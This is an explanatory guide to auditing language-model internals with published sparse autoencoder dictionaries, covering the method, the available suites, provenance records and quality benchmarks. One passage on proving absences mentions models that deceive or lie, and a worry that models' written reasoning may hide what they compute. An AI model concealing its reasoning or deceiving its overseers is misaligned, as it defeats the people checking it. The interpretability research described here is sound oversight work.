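# Auditing a language model's features from outside with published sparse autoencoder dictionaries

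## What a published dictionary is and what an outside auditor can ask of it

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned parts from a long list, called its dictionary, which may run to a million entries. Many of the entries respond to something a person would recognise, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. Developers and research groups publish dictionaries for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outside auditors can examine what a model represents internally. How reliable their findings are depends partly on things they don't control.

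### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a long row of numbers, called its activations. We can treat this row as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. If each number tracked one recognisable thing, an auditor could read the row directly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this seems to be rare in large language models, where a typical neuron (one of the numbers inside a layer) responds to several unrelated things.

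They proposed that a feature, a variable the model itself uses, corresponds to a direction in the space and need not line up with any single neuron. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This causes interference, because each active feature also looks like a weak activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The interference is low if most features are inactive most of the time.

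To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to check. Each network had to compress twenty made-up features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept only the five most important features. A network that ended in a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, did the same when the features were always on. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues say it's unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

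Researchers have since disputed this premise. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons, which are in the image model InceptionV1, and that researchers can read most neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. If neurons turn out to be readable, auditors will need dictionaries less. But many published dictionaries describe the residual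 stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and it has no neurons of its own that auditors could read instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition after the fact. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long and mostly empty list of values, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give a formula for each step. The encoder computes

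$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}} + \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x}),$$

and the decoder then computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here **x** is the activation, with n numbers, and **f**(**x**) is the list, with M numbers, where M is much larger than n. Each of the M entries is a latent. Each latent owns one column of the decoder matrix, which is its direction in activation space, and its value is the amount of that direction in the sum. M is the dictionary's width. Training adjusts the matrices **W** and the offsets **b** to make this loss small:

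$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the decoder fails to rebuild. The right-hand term is λ times the number of active (nonzero) latents. That number, averaged over many tokens, is the dictionary's L0.

The function σ decides which latents stay active, and three versions are common. ReLU keeps every positive value, so training penalizes the size of the values, instead of the number of active latents, to push most of them to zero. TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and discards the rest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

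An invented example shows the machinery at work. Suppose the activation at some token in a French court ruling is (2.2, 4.6, 2.0, 0.2), and the dictionary has six latents. Six directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some of them overlap. Let the offsets be zero and every threshold 0.5, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. (Lieberum and colleagues start training from that last arrangement, though the two matrices are then free to drift apart.)

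| Latent | Label | Direction | Before threshold | After threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | Legal language | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Negation | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Sarcasm | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | Computer code | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | −4.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Sport | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |

Each value before the threshold comes from multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up. For French text that is 2.2 × 0.6 + 4.6 × 0.8 = 5.0. Three latents survive, and the decoder adds up their directions:

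5.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0, 1, 0) + 1.0 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) = (2.2, 4.6, 2.0, 0).

The rebuilt activation lacks the final 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. With λ at 0.05, the three active latents add a penalty of 0.15, which brings the loss to 0.19. Keeping the sarcasm latent as well would reduce the error to zero but increase the penalty to 0.20, so it would raise the loss. The sport latent's 0.1 comes entirely from its overlap with the other directions, and the threshold that removes this interference also removes the faint trace of sarcasm. The sarcasm latent's value is therefore zero even though the activation contained some sarcasm.

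The labels in the table are convenient but can mislead, because latents, features and concepts are different things. A latent is something the SAE learned. A feature is something the model is thought to use. A concept is a human idea that the auditor pins down with a definition or a set of labelled examples, such as five hundred sentences that annotators marked as sarcastic. Earlier papers used "feature" for both the learned unit and the model's own variable, and Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" to keep them apart. The publisher's page for general readers, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, describes a feature that "lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept", which conflates all three. Any of the three can exist without the others. A latent labelled "sarcasm" may actually track exclamation marks, and a model may use variables that nobody has a word for. Elhage and colleagues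 found "feature" itself hard to define and offered three working definitions.

### The auditor's position

An outside auditor has the model's open weights and a dictionary that someone else trained. The auditor can put any text through the model, record the activations, apply the encoder, change a latent's value and run the rest of the model with that change. The auditor didn't choose the SAE's training text, width, sparsity or seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights.

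Few outsiders have the computing power and storage to make these choices themselves. For the first Gemma Scope suite, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Auditors therefore use published dictionaries and accept the publisher's choices. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries on the kind of text that Gemma 3 learned from, and adapted them for the chat models with prompts from two public chat collections. An auditor interested in hospital triage notes, for example, depends on how well that text covers them. The dictionaries' target L0 ranges from 10 to 150, so one may describe an activation with about ten latents and another with fifteen times as many. A wider dictionary may replace one general latent with several specific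 ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that changing the random seed also yields a partly different set of latents from the same data.

### Four questions to put to a dictionary

An auditor may want to know whether the model represents some concept, when a particular latent fires (becomes active), whether that latent affects what the model does, or whether something is absent from the model. It's easy to answer one of these questions and report the result as an answer to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between recovering a model's hidden structure, describing what a latent means, identifying a computation the model actually performs, and being useful for a task. They warn that success at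 one does not imply success at another.

To find out whether a model represents a concept, the auditor collects texts with and without it and looks for a latent whose values separate them on fresh examples. A clear separation shows that the information is present, but not that the model has combined it into a feature. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model with a detector for dog heads, and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer earlier. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from raw activations, will find a "dog detector" in that earlier layer too, because snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog very well. A latent could separate the auditor's examples because of the same kind of correlation.

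An auditor can often give a good answer to the more modest question of when a latent fires. The latent's label is a hypothesis that new text can refute. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of texts on which the latent fired, and as better supported if it predicts when the latent will and won't fire on unseen texts. The hardest test uses near misses, which for a supposed sarcasm latent would be sincere sentences with the same vocabulary and exclamation marks as sarcastic ones.

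To test whether a latent affects behaviour, the auditor changes its value, adds the resulting change in the SAE's reconstruction to the activation, and compares the model's output before and after. In the worked example, switching off the legal language latent subtracts 2.0 × (0, 0, 1, 0) and leaves (2.2, 4.6, 0, 0.2). This keeps the 0.2, which the SAE's reconstruction leaves out. An auditor who replaced the activation with the reconstruction would delete the 0.2 as well, and could then mistake the effect of losing it for the effect of the latent.

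Even a careful edit can give misleading results. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction mixes two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other can change the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes a signal from the first to the second, which changes the model's answer through a pathway the model was not using. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake if the model computes something in two redundant ways, because switching off one changes nothing and a latent that the model uses appears unused.

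Absence is the hardest of the four to establish. A single good latent can show that a concept is present, but a claim of absence covers every layer, direction, combination of directions and possible input text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a search for a latent can fail because of where the SAE was attached, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder. The sarcasm latent in the worked example failed because the signal was faint. If the dictionary had contained no such latent, the auditor would have searched all the labels and found nothing, because the evidence would have been in the reconstruction error.

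An SAE can also miss a feature even when its reconstruction error is low. Suppose the model had a dedicated feature for French legal text, and its direction lay between the directions for French text and legal language. The SAE could reconstruct it perfectly by combining its latents for French text and legal language, and the dictionary would have no entry for the feature itself. McDougall and colleagues accept that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they list measuring how much is missed and how much that matters as an open problem.

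The problem is worse for rare concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. If a concept occurs once per million tokens on average, and its occurrences are independent, a sample of a million tokens has about a 37% chance of containing no instance. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly three million tokens, and even then the auditor may have only one instance to work with.

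Researchers hoped to prove absences before the dictionary suites were published. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never, for instance, deliberately deceive, and they thought that being able to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a significant step, because a complete list would let one check a statement about every feature the model has. They suggested trying to show that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. They did not aim to show that "there is no deception feature", since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. Olah repeated the hope the next year, with "a model will never lie" as the sort of claim it might support, and called the idea vague and highly speculative. The idea that a dictionary might support a safety claim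 comes from Elhage and colleagues, who considered training one on a finished model as one way to get a complete list.

The hope that a dictionary could list all of a model's features has not fared well. Paulo and Belrose observed that it presupposes a single objective way of dividing a model into features. After comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds, they concluded that a dictionary is a useful decomposition but should not be treated as an exhaustive list. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, where most of this thinking began, has moved over the past year from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, since there is more misbehaviour to investigate and a growing worry that models'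 written reasoning will reveal less of what they compute. These reasons don't show whether a complete list is possible.

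## Choosing a dictionary from the published suites

An auditor can only use dictionaries published for the model being audited. Google's Gemma 3 models have hundreds each, while the interpretability company Goodfire has published one for Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor also needs to know how the publisher made each dictionary and whether it removed any latents afterwards.

### The suites

Google DeepMind has published the largest suites, including the original Gemma Scope, released in July 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). Lieberum and colleagues trained its dictionaries on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on three layers of the 27B model. They published more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting each sparsity level separately. Gemma 2 is now two generations old, but auditors will still come across this suite in the research literature.

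In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 for the five sizes of Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. Each size has a base version, which Google trained to predict text, and a chat version, which Google then trained to follow instructions. Both versions have dictionaries for three activation sites in each layer. Two of these are the outputs of the layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and of its MLP part, which processes each token separately. The third is the residual stream after both parts have added their output to it. McDougall and colleagues chose these widths and L0 targets:

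| Layers | Widths | Target L0 | Extra seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | None |
| Four chosen layers | 16k, 64k, 256k, and 1m for the residual stream only | 10, 50, 150 | For one combination of width and L0 |

The four chosen layers are at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, which means layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. The 4B model has 34 layers, so the grid has about 530 dictionaries for its chat version alone, not counting any extra seeds. Publishers round the widths differently, so "256k" and "262k" both mean 262,144 latents. The release also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and other tools for tracing computations across layers.

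Llama has two main suites, and they differ a lot. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) covered all 32 layers of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained dictionaries at the same three sites and added transcoders, all in widths of 32K and 128K, for a total of 256 trained networks. They trained on SlimPajama, a public text collection, so an auditor can check how often a concept occurs in it. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens. When they tested two of the dictionaries on documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

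Goodfire's dictionaries cover one layer in each of two chat models, layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B (L0 of 91) and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B (L0 of 121). Goodfire built on its earlier work with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one. These figures include both harmful latents, mostly about graphic descriptions of crime, and dead latents, which never fire. In an audit of harmful content, a latent could therefore be missing only because Goodfire deleted it. The figures apply to the versions behind Goodfire's paid interface, and McGrath and colleagues offered safety researchers access to the unfiltered ones. An auditor who downloads the open weights should ask Goodfire whether it filtered those too.

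In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released residual-stream dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team used the base version of six models and the chat version of one, Qwen3.5-27B. It trained the dictionaries on in-house text that outsiders can't inspect. Five of the models have dictionaries of a single width, so an auditor can't test whether a result depends on width. The other two, both mixture-of-experts models, have dictionaries of two widths, but the 32K dictionaries keep 50 latents per token and the 128K ones keep 100, so width and sparsity change together.

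For newer models, auditors often depend on dictionaries trained by individual researchers. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, lists sets by David Chanin for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and sets by other researchers for Olmo 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The community suite *gemma-loupe* has a dictionary of 49,152 latents for each of the 35 text layers in Gemma 4 E2B. Some of these projects had narrow aims. Each dictionary in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* was trained on 110 million tokens of code, whereas Lieberum and colleagues used at least 4 billion tokens of general text. The lack of a latent for a medical concept in the code suite is therefore very little evidence that Qwen doesn't represent that concept.

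### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia has a page for each latent, showing the texts on which it fires most strongly and usually a label written by a language model. Auditors can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, either by label or by running their own text through the model. This finds candidates quickly, but a failed search is weak evidence that the dictionary has no matching latent. For the Goodfire 70B dictionary, Neuronpedia built its pages from 1.28 million tokens (10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each), so the page for a very rare latent may have almost no examples. Latent 45033 in that dictionary has the label "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" and no score for how well the label fits. Labels may also be published later than the weights. When McDougall and colleagues published Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia expected to be generating labels until late January 2026.

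SAELens is a Python library that loads a published dictionary from its release name and an identifier. It also returns the publisher's original configuration file, which is useful for checking how the dictionary was trained. However, some identifiers are shortcuts that omit the L0. An example in the SAELens documentation loads a Gemma Scope dictionary as "layer_12/width_16k/canonical", but Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository holds versions with L0 from 11 to 243 for a single layer and width. An auditor who records only "canonical" therefore doesn't tell readers which of several quite different dictionaries produced the result.

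### Seeds and shared starting points

When an auditor finds the same latent in two dictionaries, the second confirms the first only to the extent that their training runs were independent, and in DeepMind's suites they often weren't.

DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope from the same seed, so an auditor can't use that suite to test how much a result would change with another seed. The shared seed also makes similarities between the dictionaries harder to interpret. Two dictionaries of the same width would have started from the same random directions, which could account for some of their resemblance. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

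Gemma Scope 2 has extra seeds, but they cover only one combination of width and L0 for each set of dictionaries at the four chosen layers. The residual stream has twelve combinations at each of these layers, so an auditor who uses one of the other eleven has to assume that the seed matters about as much for that dictionary. This is doubtful because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries from different seeds had less in common when they were wider or kept more latents active.

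The chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are also not independent of the base ones. McDougall and colleagues made them by copying each base dictionary and continuing to train it on conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. This made training faster and more stable, and it makes the two versions easy to compare. But a latent for, say, medical advice in the chat dictionary may be the base dictionary's latent after a little more training. Finding it in both shows only that it survived the extra training. To test whether a fresh training run would also find it, an auditor would need a chat dictionary that started from a different seed.

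### Layer, site, version, width and L0

Choosing the layer first makes sense because it limits the other choices. In Gemma Scope 2, the 64k and 1m widths and the middle L0 target exist only at the four selected layers, which McDougall and colleagues recommend unless the auditor wants to trace whole circuits. An early layer may contain only the components of a concept, as in Olah's example of the dog-head detector. McGrath and colleagues say that dictionaries from around the middle of a model are better for steering (changing latents to alter the output), but they expect early or late layers to be better for classifying text, depending on the task. An auditor with no expectation about which layer will work best can run the same test at all four and report every result.

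The residual stream is the natural site to choose if the question is whether the model represents something, because it carries what earlier layers have passed on. The attention and MLP sites are more useful for finding out which part of a layer added the information. Reconstruction quality doesn't decide between the sites. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries disturbed the model's predictions more than those at the other two sites, while He and colleagues found that they generally disturbed predictions less. In both Gemma suites, DeepMind recorded the attention output before the layer's final linear step, so an auditor can't directly compare the directions of attention latents with those of residual-stream latents.

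The auditor should examine the version of the model that people use, which is usually the chat version. A dictionary trained on that version is preferable, but Llama Scope and most of Qwen-Scope offer only dictionaries trained on base models. There is fairly good evidence that these transfer to chat models. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. Base dictionaries hurt the model's next-token predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model. They did less well on a direct measure of how much of the activation they reconstructed.

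Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds only a few chat-specific ones, which have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a base dictionary could score well on prediction but miss the chat-specific features, which may be the ones an auditor needs to study how a chat model refuses requests.

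He and colleagues ran a similar test with about 4,000 chat histories and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They saw no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. At layer 15, inserting the 128K dictionary raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model. They warn that the smaller increase doesn't show that the dictionary fits the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors. But base dictionaries for the first Gemma 2B model did not work on its chat version, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. An auditor who uses a base dictionary on a chat model should therefore test it on the chat model's activations before searching for features.

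McDougall and colleagues generally recommend a width of 64K or 256K. A narrow concept may need a wide dictionary. Zhengfu He and colleagues found a latent for Brexit in a 128K dictionary, where the closest match in the 32K one covered historical movements in general. An auditor who wants a single latent for a broad concept may do better with a narrow dictionary. Very wide dictionaries also need a lot of memory. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary with a million latents has about 4.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model. At 32-bit precision, that takes about 19 gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues found that 16-bit precision, which halves this, made a negligible difference to the results.

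A lower L0 leaves the auditor fewer latents to read on each token but makes faint signals more likely to disappear. McDougall and colleagues recommend their "medium" setting, an L0 of 30 to 60, for most tasks. Their "large" label covers 60 to 150, so auditors should check the exact figure in each dictionary's configuration file.

These options also make it easy to find a good match by luck. One version of one Gemma 3 model has 48 residual-stream dictionaries across the four chosen layers. An auditor who tries them all and reports the best latent has 48 chances of a lucky match. It's better to choose the dictionary before searching, or at least to report how many were tried.

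### The provenance record

Readers can use a provenance record to see which dictionary the auditor used and which of these limits apply to it. Here is one for the million-latent dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its identifying details come from Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*.

| Fact | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Gemma 2 2B, base | Neuronpedia |
| Publisher and date | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Google DeepMind |
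| File | google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res/layer_12/width_1m/average_l0_107 | Neuronpedia |
| Site | Residual stream after layer 12, counting from 0 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | Neuronpedia |
| Width | 1,048,576 latents | Neuronpedia |
| L0 | 107 | Neuronpedia |
| Training text | 16 billion tokens of the kind of text Gemma 1 learned from | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Tokens left out of training | Start, end and padding markers | Lieberum and colleagues |
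| Seed | Same as the rest of the suite, with no second seed | Paulo and Belrose |
| Matching series of widths | Not part of it, because the sparsity settings differ | Lieberum and colleagues |

The last entry matters if the auditor later wants to compare widths. Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries with 16k to 524k latents at this layer using matching sparsity settings, but used a different range of settings for the million-latent dictionaries.

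The training text is easy to misidentify. Neuronpedia lists the dataset for this dictionary as the Pile, a public text collection, and does the same for a narrower dictionary on its *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. The Pile is probably the text Neuronpedia used to build its pages, since Lieberum and colleagues report training the dictionaries on the kind of text used to train Gemma 1. An auditor who copied the entry would use the wrong collection to check how common a concept is in the training text. The difference could matter for audits in languages other than English. Of the kinds of text Lieberum and colleagues tested, their dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, which they suspect is because the training text was mostly English.

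Layer numbering also differs between suites. DeepMind counts from 0, so layer 12 is the thirteenth layer, while the Qwen Team counts from 1 in its list of trained layers. Example code can also be wrong. The sample code on the Gemma Scope 2 page for the 4B chat model specifies layer 12 from the set that covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

Some dictionaries are documented in much less detail. For Goodfire's 70B dictionary, the configuration entry on Neuronpedia's *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* page reads "No Configuration Found". The auditor can take the layer and L0 from Goodfire's description, and should write "unknown" for anything the publisher hasn't disclosed. The auditor's record for every dictionary should also include the download date and the repository's revision number, because publishers change their files. For example, Google's repository for Gemma 2 2B once had a folder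 named "canonical" for the 262k width at layer 12, but a later revision deleted it.

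## Checking the dictionary's quality before relying on it

A provenance record identifies a dictionary but doesn't show whether it's any good. Researchers usually measure five things: how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct, how much substituting its reconstruction changes the model's predictions, how accurately written labels predict when latents fire, how well a few latents detect a known concept, and whether changing latents changes the model's answers as intended. An auditor can compute all five for a downloaded dictionary. Interpreting the scores is harder, because dictionaries with random parts do surprisingly well on several of these measures.

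### Reconstruction error and added loss

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, compares the dictionary's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation, **x̄**:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}.$$

Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. Explained variance is 0 for a dictionary that does no better than predicting the average activation, and negative for one that does worse.

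FVU gives most weight to whatever makes up most of the activation. In the French court ruling example, the activation's squared length was 30.04 and the squared error was 0.04. If the average activation were zero and every token were like this one, FVU would be about 0.13%, which looks excellent even though the dictionary lost the sarcasm completely. Real dictionaries have a much higher FVU. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that left about 15% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 160, and FVU doesn't identify what that 15% contains.

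To measure added loss, the auditor replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model and records how much worse it predicts the next token. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found an increase of 0.162, which means that the model gave the correct token about 15% less probability, on a geometric average. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative version, which compares the increase with the one from replacing the activations with zeros. This can make a dictionary look better than it is, because using zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the loss is normally 2.5, rises to 2.7 with the dictionary and rises to 12.5 with zeros. The dictionary's increase is only 2% of the increase with zeros, but 0.2 is still substantial. It's better to report the raw increase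 as well.

Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a dictionary that missed a concept found once in a million tokens would score almost the same as one that captured it.

### Interpretation, probing and editing scores

Automatic interpretation uses two language models, or one model in two roles. The first reads texts that activate a latent and writes a label for it. The second uses only the label to predict which new texts will activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues showed the labelling model up to 15 texts that activated the latent most strongly, then tested the label on 100 texts. Half of these activated the latent, at various strengths, and half didn't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

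Heap and colleagues mainly used a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on them. In another variant, detection, the judge only has to pick out the texts that contain an activating token.

These tests are easy to pass if the texts that don't activate the latent are chosen at random. Suppose a latent fires only on drug dosages but is labelled "medical text". The label fits every text that activates the latent, and few random texts are medical, so it scores well despite being much too broad. A dictionary's average score also hides its badly labelled latents, so auditors need the score of each latent they rely on. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

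Sparse probing starts from labelled examples of a concept. The auditor picks the k latents whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on those latents and tests it on new examples. With k = 1, a high score means that one latent separates the examples well. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary will match a concept by chance. A larger k makes the test more forgiving, because the classifier can assemble the concept from latents that each track something else. (Coverage scores, which the next section explains, extend this kind of test to the auditor's own list of concepts.)

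Researchers often use the RAVEL benchmark to test causal editing. The tester gives the model a statement about Paris, for example, and replaces some of the latent values at the word "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A training procedure chooses which latents to replace. If the edit works, the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and leaving other facts alone.

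An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the target and 1 on everything else, so its combined score, the average of the two, would be 0.5. A dictionary with a score of 0.5 may therefore be useless for editing. A high score measures the effect of all the latents the procedure selected together, so it doesn't show that any one labelled latent controls the fact.

### SAEBench and whether the scores agree

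*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines these scores in a single test suite, with a results browser on Neuronpedia. The suite also tests for feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place, and for unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model by changing latents.

Two further tests measure how selectively the dictionary's latents can be used to remove a concept. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the tester trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the tester switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work.

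*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of the suite's tests. To measure their noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary (65k latents, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B), changing only the test's random seed. The right-hand column below shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is probably real, at the 95% level.

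| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin found that the most reliable test overall was the 113-dataset version of probing, which was added to the suite later. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score.

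The tests agree only when the dictionaries are very different. Chanin trained four dictionaries that varied in design and sparsity, ranked them by each informative test and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For four variants of one design that differed in one setting, the average was 0.08. Probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to rank these variants in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

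Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, and on several tests a different variant scored best for each seed. Only seven of the 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. An auditor choosing between two similar dictionaries from one suite therefore shouldn't rely on a small difference in SAEBench scores.

SCR and TPP have worse problems. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin also ran the tests on artificial activations whose true features were known, and included a perfect dictionary made from those features. It scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on SCR. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, and auditors should probably ignore these scores in a publisher's report.

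Sparse probing did much better on the artificial data. Across the tasks that the dictionaries should have been able to do, its scores correlated with the true quality of their directions at between 0.48 and 0.87. But for single features, probing with 16 latents was more than 99% accurate for almost every trained dictionary, even though the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.) A near-perfect probing score therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary has found the right directions.

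### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary needs to learn much to score well. They trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three kinds of control, using the same text and settings:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
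- In the frozen encoder, the random encoder weights stay fixed, so training can change a latent's threshold and its direction but not the pattern it responds to.

In their headline comparison, the controls scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The detailed results, averaged over three seeds, are less even. These are for one popular design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160:

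| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matched the trained dictionary on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for probing but only 0.554 for editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 for editing but was worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same comparison at another layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B. Across 30 comparisons per score, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. With three seeds each, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. It is therefore too strong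 to say that the controls matched the trained dictionary, although the gaps are small enough to be worrying.

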